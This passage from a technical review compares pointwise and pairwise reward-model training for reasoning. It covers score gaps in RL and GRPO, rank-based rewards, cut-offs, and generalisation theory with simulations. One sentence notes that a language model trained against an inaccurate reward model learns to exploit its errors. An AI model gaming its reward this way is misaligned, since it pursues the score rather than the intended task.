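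Tuning c cannot correct for every change of scale, because the search averages scores over visits. Suppose two visits to one step both return a score of 0.5, and two visits to another return 0.1 and 0.8. The first step has the higher average, 0.5 against 0.45. Squaring the scores keeps them in the same order, but the averages become 0.25 and 0.325, so the second step now has the higher average.

SCPRM's search uses the same formula, with its rewards as the values. Those rewards are logarithms with no lower limit, and the pairwise losses keep falling as the gaps between rewards widen, so longer training could change the balance between value and bonus. The claim that a correct ordering is enough holds only for the last stage of the system, which takes the k highest-scoring paths.

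### Why reinforcement learning depends on gaps

In reinforcement learning, developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' probabilities. With β as the strength of the penalty, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

and the best possible trained model is

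$$\pi(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Here π_ref(y) is the original probability of path y, and Z makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Adding a constant to every score for one question changes nothing, because Z cancels it out. But the gaps between scores matter, so two reward models that agree on the order can produce very different language models. Suppose solutions A and B start out equally likely and β is 0.1. If one reward model scores A higher than B by 0.4, A becomes about 55 times as likely as B. If the other scores A higher by 0.04, A becomes only about 1.5 times as likely.

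The gaps between scores also affect how fast training works. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to the reward variance raised to the power −1/3. The variance measures how far apart the scores are for outputs the language model is likely to write. Making all the gaps ten times smaller divides the variance by 100 and makes this minimum time 4.6 times as long. Scores can be arbitrarily close together and still be in the correct order, so training can be arbitrarily slow even when the reward model's ordering is perfect.

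A test of this used a 2.8-billion-parameter language model, with an existing reward model supplying the "true" reward. Five trained reward models correctly ranked 59% to 66% of pairs of the language model's own outputs, and their variances ranged from 0.31 to 0.63. A sixth kept the true order perfectly but had a variance of only 0.11. Training with the perfectly ordered model raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training with less accurate ones. After one pass through the data, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the model's own outputs. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models, one of which was built to have low variance.

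Accuracy still matters in longer runs. With an inaccurate reward model, the true reward stops rising sooner and may start to fall as the language model learns to exploit the errors.

### What group normalisation removes

GRPO, the algorithm that Agrawal and colleagues used to test PRISM, samples a group of solutions to each question and rescales their scores:

$$A_k = \frac{s_k - \text{mean}(s)}{\text{std}(s)}.$$

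The result, called the *advantage*, determines how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of solution k. Subtracting the mean removes the overall level of the question's rewards, and dividing by the standard deviation removes their scale. Some versions of GRPO skip the division, so their advantages still depend on the scale of the rewards.

The advantages still depend on the relative sizes of the gaps between scores. The earlier scores of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.7 for solutions A, B and C give advantages of 0.98, −1.37 and 0.39. If A's score rises from 0.8 to 8, the order stays the same, but the advantages become 1.41, −0.75 and −0.66. Training would now make C less likely instead of more likely, because A's extreme score raises the mean above C's score.

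### Replacing scores with ranks

*Reinforcement Learning with Relative Rewards* (RLRR), a method from January 2026, removes this dependence. Niu, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Absolute to Relative*, argue that the scores of pairwise reward models are unreliable for GRPO because the Bradley-Terry loss always rewards wider gaps. The "pure" version of RLRR replaces each score with an evenly spaced value based on its rank ρ among G solutions:

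$$s = \frac{G-\rho}{G-1}.$$

With five solutions, the rewards are 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, whatever the original scores were. *GOPO* (2026) uses a similar rule for tasks without checkable answers and sets the advantages directly, spacing them evenly from 2 to −2. Either rule makes the order sufficient but discards information about quality. Two solutions next to each other in the ranking get the same spacing whether they are nearly equal or one is excellent and the other useless.

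RLRR's hybrid version is for questions with an answer key. It gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, plus a bonus of at most 0.1 for rank. Ordinary GRPO learns nothing when every answer in a group is right, because all the advantages are zero. The bonus creates differences within such groups. A clipping rule then prevents right answers from getting a substantial negative advantage and wrong ones from getting a substantial positive one.

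Niu and colleagues trained two models with both versions. To rank the solutions, they used a model that reads four at a time and outputs an order, and they then moved right answers above wrong ones and favoured shorter right answers. The table shows average accuracy in percent on eight mathematics and two logic benchmarks:

| Model and benchmarks | GRPO | Best other baseline | RLRR, hybrid | RLRR, pure |
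|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, mathematics | 53.4 | 54.2 | 55.4 | 55.5 |
| 1.5B, logic | 12.5 | 17.6 | 24.8 | 18.8 |
| 8B, mathematics | 62.9 | 64.2 | 65.9 | 64.1 |
| 8B, logic | 54.3 | 63.3 | 64.8 | 61.9 |

These are clear gains over GRPO, but most of the improvement may not come from the ranking. In a separate test on four mathematics benchmarks, GRPO averaged 36.3% and RLRR 38.0%. A version that kept right answers above wrong ones but shuffled the order among the right answers and among the wrong ones reached 37.5%, about 70% of the gain. The clipping rule probably explains this. When every answer is right, some get a positive advantage and the rest get almost none, so training reinforces right answers that GRPO would have ignored.

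Larger groups of solutions help in a similar way, because they more often contain both right and wrong answers. With 16 solutions per question instead of 8, GRPO and RLRR both averaged 55.4% on the eight mathematics benchmarks.

The writing experiments test replacing scores with ranks more directly, because they have no answer key. Niu and colleagues took two existing reward models and trained the same language model on either their scores or the resulting ranks. Training on ranks instead of scores raised the overall writing score from 72.9 to 73.6 with one reward model and from 73.1 to 74.7 with the other. These modest gains support the idea that the sizes of the scores contain some harmful noise.

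### Why cut-offs need levels

If every sampled solution is wrong, a perfect ordering still puts one of them first. A system that should decline to answer in this case needs an absolute score to compare against a threshold. Any rule that compares solutions to different questions, such as keeping the best 30% of a large collection as training data, also needs absolute scores.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, tested this kind of selection on chat replies with human ratings from 0 to 4. Squared error on several replies to one prompt splits into two parts, one for the differences between the replies and one for their average. They trained otherwise identical models with and without the part for the average. The larger model ranked 76.1% of pairs of replies to the same prompt correctly without that part and 75.3% with it. But when each model selected the top 30% of replies across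 all prompts, the model trained on both parts chose replies with a mean rating 0.12 points higher.

Pairwise models can still learn useful score levels by accident. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski took six public reward models, three of them trained on pairs, and subtracted from each score the model's average score for other replies to the same prompt. This leaves every best-of-n choice unchanged, but it lowered the mean rating of the selected replies for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. A pairwise model had the largest drop.

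A cut-off can be unreliable even when the score levels are useful. For five of the six models, a cut-off that kept 30% of the replies in one half of the data kept between 46% and 60% in a newer data set. At least two of those five were trained on absolute ratings, so pointwise training did not solve the problem.

The table lists what each use needs from the scores. A use needs gaps if its result can change when we stretch or squeeze the scores for one question without changing their order. It needs levels if its result can change when we add a constant to all of those scores.

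| Use | Order | Gaps | Levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n, or a fixed number of top paths | Within a question | No | No |
| Beam search | Among all competing prefixes | No | No |
| Monte Carlo tree search | Within a question | Yes, relative to c | No |
| Voting by total score | Within a question | Yes | Yes |
| KL-regularised reinforcement learning | Within a question | Yes, relative to β | No |
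| GRPO on scores | Within a question | Yes, but not the overall scale | No |
| GRPO on ranks | Within a question | No | No |
| Selecting data across questions | Across questions | Yes | Yes |
| Cut-offs and abstention | Across questions | Yes | Yes |
| Sampling budgets | Across questions | Yes | Yes |

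## Which target generalises better to new problems?

Best-of-n only requires a reward model to rank solutions to the same question correctly, but the model learns to do this from its training questions and developers then use it on new ones. Chen and colleagues argue that fitting each path's reward separately can make a model generalise worse, but *SCPRM* contains no experiment that isolates this effect.

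The most direct evidence comes from *Pointwise or Pairwise*, a September 2026 paper by Junghyun Lee and colleagues. They compared a pointwise and a pairwise loss on the same numerical rewards and worked out when each should pick better answers to new questions. The pairwise loss does better when rewards differ a lot between questions for reasons unrelated to the answers. Otherwise the pointwise loss can do better, because it uses information that the pairwise loss discards.

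Earlier experiments gave mixed results. The paper describes a 2017 study of Atari games in which neither loss was consistently better, and a 2026 study in which a pairwise loss ranked speech samples by quality more accurately. Wang and colleagues found almost no difference between the best model of each kind on matched chat data.

### Comparing does not make the labels cleaner

Older research on this choice mostly concerns human judges. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014), Shah, Parekh and colleagues ran tasks with crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and found that comparisons were less noisy than scores and usually faster to collect, but generally gave less information. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) proves that the worst-case error shrinks at the same rate with either kind of data, so the better choice depends on how noisy each kind is, not how much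 data there is. *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (2023) proves a better guarantee for learning from preferences when human ratings are extremely biased, but shows no provable advantage when the preferences are just as biased.

These results don't explain why pairs would help when they come from the scores themselves, as they usually do in reasoning. If two success rates each have independent noise with variance σ², their difference has noise with variance 2σ². Subtraction makes the label noisier, so any benefit has to come from removing something the two scores share.

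### Two estimators and a question-only term

Suppose the training data contain N_x questions with N_a answers each, or N = N_x N_a answers in total. An answer can be a whole solution, or a single step if the prefix counts as part of the question. Write r_ij for the measured reward of answer j to question i, and f_ij for the model's score. *Value regression* is ordinary squared error:

$$L_{\text{VR}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\left(f_{ij} - r_{ij}\right)^2.$$

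*Value difference regression*, or difference regression for short, trains the gap between two scores to match the gap between the two rewards:

$$L_{\text{VDR}} = \frac{1}{N_x}\sum_{i}\frac{1}{\binom{N_a}{2}}\sum_{j<k}\left[(f_{ij}-f_{ik}) - (r_{ij}-r_{ik})\right]^2.$$

A question with 512 answers has 130,816 pairs, but the difference regression loss can be computed without comparing them. Subtracting the question's average error from each answer's error, f − r, and summing the squared results gives the same loss up to a constant factor. Difference regression is therefore squared error that ignores the model's average error on each question.

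The theory assumes that the true reward of answer a to question x has two parts:

$$r^*(x,a) = f^*(x,a) + b^*(x).$$

The model can learn f\*. The *question-only term* b\* can be anything that is the same for every answer to a question, such as difficulty. A hard question lowers the success rate of every solution. b\* cancels in difference regression because it doesn't affect the gap between two answers to the same question.

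The measure of success is *regret* on new questions, which is the reward of the best available answer minus the reward of the answer the model ranks first.

### How difficulty can reverse a ranking

Imagine a reward model that sees only one feature of a solution, the number of steps that check earlier work. Each extra check raises the success rate by 0.1, but the solver checks more when the question is hard. The training data contain two questions with two solutions each:

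| Question | Checks | Success rate | Score, value regression | Score, difference regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | 0.8 | 0.89 | 0.1 |
| Easy | 2 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.2 |
| Hard | 3 | 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.3 |
| Hard | 4 | 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.4 |

Value regression fits the line 1.15 − 0.26 × checks, which ranks the worse solution first on both questions. On a new question, it would pick the solution with the fewest checks. The fitted line has a total squared error of 0.16, while a line with the correct slope of 0.1 would have 0.81, so minimising the loss leads to the wrong slope.

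Difference regression learns from two gaps. In both, one more check goes with 0.1 more success, so it finds the correct slope and ranks both pairs correctly. But its scores can't be compared across questions, since it scores the hard question's solutions higher than the easy one's.

The reversal happens because this model has no feature for question difficulty. If difficulty were added as a second feature, value regression would also give the slope of 0.1. A language model can often predict difficulty from the text of the question, so only the part of b\* that it fails to predict causes harm.

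### More questions or more answers

The paper's guarantees put an upper limit on the *centred error*. This is the mean squared difference between scores and true rewards after subtracting each question's average from both. Suppose training chooses among M candidate models. Leaving out constant factors, the limits that hold with probability at least 1 − δ are

$$\text{value regression:}\quad 2\varepsilon + \left(\frac{F^2 + FR}{N_x} + \frac{\sigma^2}{N}\right)\log\frac{M}{\delta},$$

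$$\text{difference regression:}\quad \left(\frac{F^2}{N_x} + \frac{\sigma^2 + FR}{N}\right)\log\frac{M}{\delta}.$$

Here ε is the smallest mean squared error that any candidate achieves on the true rewards, F is the largest score a candidate can give, R is the largest reward, and σ² is the noise variance.

Terms divided by N shrink when the developer adds either questions or more answers to the same questions, but terms divided by N_x shrink only with more questions. Both limits contain F²/N_x, because extra answers to old questions can't show how a model will do on new ones.

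Value regression has an additional term, 2ε, which more data cannot reduce, even when ε is above zero only because of b\*. It also divides FR by the number of questions, whereas difference regression divides it by the number of answers. With 800 questions and 64 answers each, difference regression divides by 51,200 instead of 800. The improvement matters most when R is much larger than F, as when rewards vary widely between questions but little between answers to the same question.

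Value regression has smaller constant factors than difference regression. Its noise term has a factor of 18, against 32 for difference regression. Its FR term has a factor of 4, against about 21, so difference regression has the smaller FR term only when there are at least six answers per question.

These limits also imply limits on regret, which is at most 2√(C − 1) times the square root of the centred error. C is larger when the answers that a candidate model might choose are rarer in the data. If such an answer makes up 1% of the samples for each question, C is 100 and the factor is about 20. A solver hardly ever writes the same full solution twice, so C would be enormous for whole solutions and the guarantee almost useless. It is more useful for a small set of candidate steps.

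### A case where more data makes things worse

An upper limit that contains ε doesn't prove that value regression really suffers from it. The paper proves this with a *separation theorem*, which constructs a case where value regression fails and difference regression succeeds. The case has two questions and two kinds of answer, and these are the true rewards if the largest possible reward is 1:

| | First kind of answer | Second kind of answer |
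|---|---|---|
| Easy question | 0.875 | 0.75 |
| Hard question | 0.125 | 0 |

The first kind has a reward 0.125 higher than the second on both questions, but the solver produces it 25% of the time on the easy question and 75% of the time on the hard one. In the data, the first kind therefore has an average reward of 0.3125 and the second kind 0.5625.

Training chooses between two scoring rules, neither of which depends on the question. One gives the true advantage, 0.125 for the first kind and 0 for the second. The other gives the averages. The mean squared error is 0.105 for the averages and 0.281 for the true advantage, so value regression tends to choose the averages and then picks the worse answer every time. Adding an adjustable constant wouldn't prevent this, because the true advantage would still have the higher error, at 0.141.

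More data make value regression more likely to fail. With 100 random draws of a question, it chooses the wrong rule with a probability above 99.9%. Difference regression can identify the correct rule from one draw that contains both kinds of answer. With 100 draws and at least two answers per draw, its chance of failing is below 10⁻²⁰.

Differencing can't remove errors that vary between answers to the same question. When the question-only assumption doesn't hold, the paper proves that every learning method, pointwise or pairwise, has some case in which its expected regret is at least

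$$\frac{1}{48}\left(\sqrt{C\varepsilon} + R\sqrt{\frac{C\log_2 M}{N}}\right).$$

Such a case exists for any sufficiently large amount of data, and the first term does not depend on N.

### When differencing costs accuracy

The comparison is closer for *linear models*, where the score is a weighted sum of d features. If there is no question-only term and the model can represent the true rewards, the limits on the centred error are roughly

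$$\text{value regression:}\quad \frac{\sigma^2 d}{N} + \frac{R^2\alpha_0^2 d}{N^2}, \qquad \text{difference regression:}\quad \frac{\sigma^2 d_C}{N} + \frac{R^2\alpha_C^2 d_C}{N^2}.$$

The number d_C counts the independent ways in which answers to one question differ, and it never exceeds d. The constant α₀ measures how extreme the most unusual answer's features are, and α_C measures this for differences between answers. Either constant can be much larger than the other. A sharper analysis also replaces d in value regression's noise term with a number no larger than d_C, so difference regression has no advantage in that term either.

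The paper's one-dimensional example shows how differencing can increase the variance. There is one question, and each answer has a single feature φ, which is 1 for a common answer and 2 for a rare one. The rare answer makes up a share p of the data. The constants are

$$\alpha_0 = \frac{2}{\sqrt{1+3p}}, \qquad \alpha_C = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2p(1-p)}}.$$

For p = 0.02, these are 1.94 and 5.05. As p approaches 0, α₀ approaches 2 but α_C grows without limit.

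Suppose the true reward is θφ and the model must learn θ. Value regression can use every answer to estimate θ, because a common answer's reward is θ plus noise. With 1,000 answers and a noise standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error of its estimate is about 0.015. Difference regression can use only pairs of one common and one rare answer, which make up 3.9% of all pairs. Its standard error is about 0.113, seven times as large.

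A term b that depends only on the question cancels in difference regression but shifts value regression's estimate of θ by about 0.96b. Counting both bias and variance, value regression is more accurate when |b| is below about 0.12, and difference regression is more accurate above that.

Value regression's advantage here depends on the strong assumption that a common answer is worth exactly θ. If the model also had an adjustable constant, the level of the rewards would carry no information about θ, and both methods would be equally accurate.

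A second example in the paper favours differencing. One feature marks a rare type of question and is the same for every answer to a given question. Differencing cancels this feature, so only value regression has to learn a weight for it. If 2% of questions are of the rare type, α₀ is 5.05 and α_C is 1.41.

In reasoning data, the rare answer could be a correct step on a question where the solver nearly always makes the same mistake. Sun and colleagues paired replies to different prompts, which can make up for a lack of variety. However, b\* doesn't cancel between two questions, so these pairs can bring back the bias.

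### The trade-off in a simulation

To test both effects together, Junghyun Lee's team simulated questions with eight possible answers, placed at the corners of a cube. The reward depends on only one direction of the cube, so the four answers on one side are equally good and the other four equally bad. For each question, the simulated solver favours one side and gives an answer from the other with probability δ. The training data contain 200 questions with eight sampled answers each. At δ = 0.02, only about 30 of those questions have answers from both sides.

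β is the typical size of the question-only term, on a scale where the learnable part of the reward has size 1. The table shows the regret of value regression minus that of difference regression, so a negative number means value regression did better. Guessing the side at random would give a regret of about 0.84.

| β | δ = 0 | δ = 0.02 | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.10 | δ = 0.20 | δ = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
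| 0 | −0.8390 | −0.0040 | −0.0013 | −0.0007 | −0.0002 | −0.0001 |
| 0.25 | −0.8330 | +0.0014 | +0.0036 | +0.0033 | +0.0019 | 0.0000 |
| 0.5 | −0.8154 | +0.0188 | +0.0189 | +0.0157 | +0.0090 | +0.0002 |
| 1 | −0.7472 | +0.0813 | +0.0737 | +0.0592 | +0.0340 | +0.0012 |
| 2 | −0.5686 | +0.2485 | +0.2298 | +0.1978 | +0.1250 | +0.0045 |

At δ = 0.02, the difference rises from −0.0040 to +0.2485 as the question-only term grows. It crosses zero near β = 0.25, where the 95% interval is ± 0.0014 and only just reaches zero.

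Without a question-only term, value regression did better in all eight simulated problems at every δ above 0, but its largest advantage was only about half a percent of the loss from guessing. The largest advantage of difference regression was about 30% of that loss. If the data contain even a few informative comparisons, using difference regression when value regression would be better adds little loss, while the opposite mistake can add a lot.

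The δ = 0 column is an exception. With no comparisons between the two sides, difference regression can only guess which is better, but value regression can still learn this from how rewards change across questions.

A further simulation held δ at 0.02 and β at 0 and changed which direction of the cube determined the reward. When the reward depended on a direction in which the answers varied freely, both methods had a regret of 0.0003. Value regression did better once the reward depended partly on the rarely compared direction. The answers therefore have to differ in whatever makes them good or bad. For example, a difference-based model would learn almost nothing about a mistake from ten differently worded solutions that all contain it.

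### Choosing a mixture by cross-validation

Developers rarely know how large the question-only term is or how many of their comparisons are informative. The team therefore also trained models on a mixture of the two losses,

$$(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{VR}} + \alpha\,\tfrac12 L_{\text{VDR}},$$

with 21 values of α from 0 to 1. The factor of ½ puts the losses on the same scale.

They chose α by *cross-validation*. They split the 200 questions into five groups, trained on four, tested on the fifth, and repeated this until each group had been the test set. All answers to a question stayed in one group, so every test question was new to the model. They tested with the difference loss because ordinary squared error includes b\* and would favour models that had learned it.

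The method worked well whenever δ was above 0. It favoured value regression when there was no question-only term and shifted towards difference regression as that term grew. Its regret stayed close to that of the better single loss.

A fixed mixture would be less safe. In the example with the checks, the slope is positive only when α is above 0.87, so an equal mixture would still rank both pairs of solutions wrongly.

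Cross-validation failed at δ = 0 and fell further behind value regression as β grew. The held-out questions also lacked comparisons between the two sides, so the difference loss couldn't show that the model was choosing the wrong side. Holding out more questions like these wouldn't help. A developer would need answers of both kinds to the same question.

### Tests with language models

The team's larger test used 1,000 prompts from seven collections, including the mathematics sets GSM8K and MATH, programming problems and ordinary chat. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 1,000 responses to each prompt, and three public reward models supplied the numerical rewards. The team represented each response as 3,072 numbers taken from inside the Llama model and trained linear scorers on them with each loss. They used 800 prompts for training and 200 for testing.

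With 64 or more labelled responses per training prompt, difference regression had clearly lower regret than value regression under all three reward models. At 512 responses per prompt, its regret was lower by 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0%. This fits the theory, because more responses per prompt reduce the variance of both methods but don't remove value regression's bias.

However, the test used 64 labelled answers per question, while rStar-Math's preference model learns from at most four candidates per step. The rewards were also another model's scores, not checks of correctness, so the question-only term reflects both the difficulty of each prompt and that model's scoring bias on it. A reward model with all its weights trained might predict more of this term than a linear scorer.

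The mathematics test is much smaller. It used 1,000 competition problems, with Q-values from eight rounds of tree search as the rewards. One model learned the Q-values by squared error, and the other learned preferences with rStar-Math's logistic loss. Both trained on the same steps, which rStar-Math's original ablation did not ensure. Each then guided a short tree search on 100 test problems:

| Scorer | Value regression | Pairwise preferences |
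|---|---|---|
| Linear | 15% | 16% |
| Small neural network | 10% | 13% |

These differences are one problem and three problems, from a single search run per model. If the pairwise neural network solved every problem that the pointwise one did, plus three more, two equally good models would still produce a split that uneven by chance a quarter of the time. Switching from a neural network to a linear scorer made at least as much difference as switching the loss.

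The response-selection test also drew its new prompts from the same seven collections as its training prompts. For unfamiliar kinds of problem, the labels may matter more than the loss. Lee and colleagues trained reward models on mathematics and used them to choose among eight solutions to logic problems. Replacing labels from sampled continuations with their probability-based labels raised accuracy on all three logic benchmarks, from 54.2% to 59.6% on FOLIO, from 33.4% to 37.7% on LogiQA 2.0 and from 25.4% to 32.1% on LogicNLI.

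### From squared differences to ranking losses

The theorems cover squared error on differences, while SCPRM, rStar-Math and PRISM use the logistic loss. Part of the result carries over to the logistic loss, because a term that depends only on the question doesn't change which of two answers has the higher reward, and so can't affect a preference based on comparing those rewards.

The variance results may not carry over to the logistic loss, because it ignores the size of the reward gap. *Pointwise or Pairwise* leaves open both the logistic loss and the effect of choosing only some of the pairs, as rStar-Math does. The theory doesn't cover margins either.

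The team also leaves open whether the assumption about b\* holds for language models. There is reason to doubt it for success rates. Suppose a good step adds 1 to the log-odds of success on every question. It then raises a 50% success rate by 23 points, to 73%, but a 95% success rate by only 3 points, to 98%. Difficulty therefore changes the gap as well as the level, so subtraction can't remove its effect completely.

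Using log-odds as the reward would make the two gaps equal. But log-odds are infinite when all the sampled continuations succeed or all fail, which is common with only eight samples. A ranking loss avoids part of the problem because probabilities and log-odds give the same order. The squared-difference theory doesn't capture this advantage of ranking.

### What this means for SCPRM

Chen and colleagues expect better generalisation because valid paths vary, but this variety is among answers to the same question. Those differences aren't part of b\*, so they don't cancel. If the two valid glioblastoma paths had targets of 0.9 and 0.6, difference regression would learn the gap of 0.3, just as value regression would. SCPRM avoids this by never pairing two valid paths, a restriction that pairwise losses don't require in general.

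Right-or-wrong labels don't contain a difficulty term either, because a valid path gets a 1 however hard the question is. If the model can recognise valid paths, the theory gives little reason to expect a pointwise loss on these labels to generalise worse.

A term that depends only on the question could instead come from SCPRM's scoring formula. Its risk sum favours short paths, so valid paths tend to score lower on questions that need more steps. A pointwise loss that trains all valid paths towards the same target has to offset this difference. In a pairwise loss, the length penalty largely cancels when the two paths have the same length. This cancellation would be a better argument for SCPRM's pairwise loss than the one Chen and colleagues give.

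If the language model misreads a question, the closeness target can fall for every valid path for that question. SCPRM learns this target by squared error, so a shift that depends only on the question still affects that part of the model.

SCPRM's experiments also differ greatly from the conditions in which difference regression had a clear advantage. Chen and colleagues built one positive and one negative path per question for the ranking comparison, the minimum for a pairwise loss. The medical and legal questions all came from templates, so success on the test questions shows that a model can handle new facts in a familiar form, but gives little evidence about how it would handle new kinds of question.
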